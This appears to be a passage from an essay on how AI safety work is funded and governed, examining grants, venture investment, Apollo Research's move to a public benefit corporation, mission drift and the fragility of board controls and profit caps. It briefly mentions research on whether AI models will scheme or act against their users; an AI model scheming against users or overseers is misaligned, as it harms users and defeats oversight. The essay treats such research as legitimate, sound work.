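Grants for AI safety are scarce and sometimes unreliable. The FTX Future Fund granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months and then collapsed in 2022, according to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*. Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of grants depends on two AI companies listing their shares. If so, grants will be most plentiful when investors are most enthusiastic about AI, and a crash could cut them off.

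BlueDot Impact denies that ordinary investors will fund every product that could make money. Besides Stripe, it cites Slack, which was founded in 2013 even though people could message each other online in the 1980s. These examples show that a gap can last for decades, but not how often that happens, because BlueDot chose them from among the successes. BlueDot also says that Stripe's gap stayed open because nobody had worked hard or well enough on the problem, which is a better argument for founding a company than for investing in one.

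Interpretability is a closer example. Investors turned away one would-be founder in 2023, but by 2026 Goodfire could raise $150 million. Investors who backed interpretability companies early may have added a great deal, but those who joined the 2026 round probably added much less.

BlueDot's other reply is that a product can matter by arriving six months sooner. The strength of this argument depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. Six months is a quarter of the remaining time if that is two years away, but only a fortieth if it is twenty. BlueDot acts on the argument by offering up to $200,000 to founders who attend its week-long incubator, according to its *Programs*. An investor is most likely to add something with small, early sums like this, though BlueDot also has an interest in persuading people to start companies.

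Hobbhahn answers the dilemma differently in *The case for AGI safety products*. He thinks somebody has to create the market because it would otherwise take years to appear, and that firms interested only in profit would build worse products. Most of the people who understand the risks from AGI work for non-profits or leading developers, so a purely commercial firm would struggle to match their experience. It would also tend to wait until customers complain about failures, but protection against a catastrophe has to exist before the catastrophe happens.

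If Hobbhahn is right, the founder's motives matter even in a crowded market. The investor's motives may not, because an ordinary investor could back the same founder. Researchers could test his claim by giving a monitor from a safety-minded firm and one from an ordinary security company the same set of severe failures and comparing how many each catches.

Some useful work falls between the two sides of the dilemma. Hobbhahn points out that safety research may be profitable on a small scale without growing enough to interest venture capital. A firm of ten auditors that earns a steady $500,000 a year is a good business, but its profits are too small to make up for a venture fund's losses on other investments. A patient investor who accepts modest dividends could add more by funding such a firm than by funding a fashionable startup.

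Hobbhahn suggests six months of funding for researchers who don't yet know whether they have a product. The funding would turn into shares if they start a company and into a donation if they start a non-profit. The funder would take a risk that few ordinary investors would accept, and the researchers wouldn't have to invent a business plan to get paid.

### How Apollo Research became a company

In December 2024 Apollo Research was still a non-profit project, and it wrote in its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) that it had "room for funding". In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation. Its two main reasons were that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit, and that it believed safety work had to become much larger to deal with the risks.

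The new company continues its research and has a product team that builds monitoring tools. Philanthropy still pays for part of the research and for the company's governance work. The venture firm 50Y led the seed round, the company's first sale of shares to investors. Ralston's fund and Juniper Ventures also took part, and Apollo says investors offered more money than it accepted.

Suppose a company wants to raise $8 million and investors offer $12 million. If one of them withdraws an offer of $1 million, the company can still raise its $8 million from the remaining $11 million. An investor who puts in that $1 million therefore adds no money to the company, but displaces another investor, whose $1 million goes elsewhere. This indirectly helps safety if the displaced investor backs a different safety startup, but not if the money goes into an ordinary software company.

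We can infer much less from oversubscription about the first investor. Others may have joined only because 50Y had committed, and Brest and Born count such a signal as a contribution in itself. Oversubscription also doesn't prove that ordinary investors would have funded Apollo. Apollo says its investors understand and support its mission, so they may have been competing mainly with one another. In that case the group made a large difference, even though any one of them could have dropped out without consequence.

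In reply to Brest and Born, Audrey Choi argued that if it is good for a useful company to grow, it is better to attract more capital to it, even alongside investors who care only about returns. This is a sound reason to invest in a company that can use more money, but not to compete for a place in a funding round that is already full.

Who the last investor is could still matter. Sterling Speirn, who led the W. K. Kellogg Foundation, argued that an investor's particular interests can add something beyond the money. An investor who replaces someone impatient for profit may make it easier for Apollo to keep funding research that doesn't sell.

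Apollo's new company also had to pay the non-profit for the intellectual property it wanted, at a value set by an outside firm. If it had paid $500,000 for property worth $2 million, donors would in effect have given the investors $1.5 million. Even a fair price doesn't necessarily cover everything that donors paid for, such as the staff's experience and their relationships with developers. The non-profit intends to spend its remaining funds on its original mission, for example by supporting research on evaluations and scheming.

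### How a firm drifts

Mission drift is a firm's gradual move away from its stated purpose towards whatever pays better. Brest and Born describe a manufacturer of goods for poor customers that finds it can earn more by selling to richer ones. They think the danger is greatest when a firm grows and takes on investors who don't share its purpose. Microfinance, which makes small loans to poor people, began with grants and cheap loans. By 2007 investors wanted far more shares in the Mexican lender Compartamos than it was selling. Brest and Born think impact investors have done their job by this point, but warn that lenders may compromise their social missions as they become more profitable.

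Before Apollo became a company, Hobbhahn described how this could happen to a similar organisation. A firm might begin by evaluating the most advanced models, then find that many more customers want tests of ordinary ones. Or it might sell a product to pay for research, then move its best people to the product because the firm's survival depends on it. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes his fear that it is "very easy to rationalize all of these decisions in the moment". Each decision makes the next one harder to resist, because some investors and employees will have joined only for the product. He recommended a culture in which people push back on such decisions, and funders who believe in the mission.

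A commenter on *There should be more alignment driven startups* had seen several companies fail because the founders' goals conflicted with their duties to investors. The commenter proposed making every purpose-driven company a public benefit corporation, so that the law recognises its purpose from the start.

### Why special company structures are fragile

The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), doubts that legal remedies of this kind achieve much. Weiss examines three: giving control to outsiders with no financial stake, capping investors' profits, and choosing an unusual form of company.

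Anthropic protects its purpose through control of its board. An independent trust elects a growing number of its directors and will eventually elect most of them. This can stop founders and investors from using their votes to override the public interest, but the company still depends on people who can withhold money, computing power or labour. Venture investors, for example, usually pay in stages, so a startup that is running out of cash has to listen to them whoever sits on its board.

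Weiss shows that even a perfectly public-spirited director may give in to an investor. Suppose a safety feature would add 10 to a product's value to society, but the investor will shut the company down unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the director releases it because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses the 10 the feature would have added. If the product would do harm worth 5 without the feature, the director lets the company close, and society loses the 5 that the product with the feature would have been worth.

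A board with formal control of a company can still be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but investors objected, Microsoft said it would hire him, and almost all the employees threatened to leave. Five days later the board reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had supported his removal lost their seats. Outside directors can also make honest mistakes, since they rarely understand the technology as well as the founders do.

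A profit cap limits how much an investor can gain from a reckless decision. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Weiss objects that caps don't restrain an investor such as Microsoft, which may care more about early access to technology or sales of computing power. A cap can also turn a shareholder against safety. In Weiss's example, two shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 million. A safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million, so a shareholder without a cap gains $2.5 million on average. A shareholder whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the value rises and loses $5 million if it falls, and so has a reason to vote against the feature.

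This result holds only if the feature makes the company's value less certain, and many safety measures make it more certain. If a safeguard replaced an even chance of the company being worth $120 million or $80 million with a certain value of $100 million, the ordinary shareholder would be indifferent, but the capped shareholder's average payout would rise from $45 million to $50 million. A cap can therefore strengthen support for measures that work like insurance.

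A more practical weakness of caps is that a company may remove them when it needs money. According to a Reuters report that Weiss cites, a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI lifting its cap within two years. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

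The third remedy, the public benefit corporation, protects a director who gives up some profit for safety, but Weiss argues that directors of ordinary companies already have most of that protection. They can usually defend safety spending as good for the company in the long run, and courts rarely overrule them. Public benefit status does little to restrain a director who prefers profit. Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue, but there are no reported cases of such suits in Delaware, where most American startups incorporate.

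Weiss calls the whole approach "not a defective concept, but... a very fragile one", and warns that it may make capital and staff harder to attract. In a summary for ECGI, a European corporate governance institute, Weiss suggested that such structures may be better understood as public relations. The argument is mainly theoretical, and part of it depends on the value judgement that slower AI development is bad for society, whereas many people who worry about extreme risk would welcome a slowdown.

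### What Apollo's safeguards could prevent

Apollo has reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for mission directors. These directors are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Apollo's other protections include its conflict-of-interest rules.

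| Safeguard | What it could prevent | What it could not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit charter | A successful lawsuit by shareholders because the board chose safety over some profit | A board that chooses profit |
| Mission directors | A change of direction that nobody on the board questions | A majority vote against them |
| Investors who support the mission | Early pressure to sell whatever pays best | Pressure from later investors, or from the same ones after heavy losses |
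| No investment from organisations it evaluates | A developer's gaining influence as a shareholder | A developer's influence as a customer, or through control of access |
| Philanthropic support | The end of research that no customer will pay for | The transfer of the best staff to the product team |

The mission directors hold one seat of three, and would hold two of six, so the other directors could outvote them in both cases. Apollo says it is still working on further protections. Weiss notes that even an ordinary company can give chosen shareholders a veto over particular decisions. Letting someone with no stake in the product veto the closure of the scheming research would be a stronger protection than a minority of seats, though it wouldn't help if the company ran out of money.

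Apollo has so far shown little sign of drifting from its purpose. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that its researchers would concentrate on whether and how scheming will arise in future models, and that evaluating present models had become their second priority. A firm that wanted only to please customers would probably have done the reverse. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in December Apollo said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed their four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Apollo risked annoying one of its most important customers by saying so.

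But the company is less than a year old and has recently raised money, so its investors have had little opportunity to use the leverage that Weiss describes. They will have more opportunity when it needs to raise money again, especially if Watcher is selling badly or customers want a version without the checks for loss of control.
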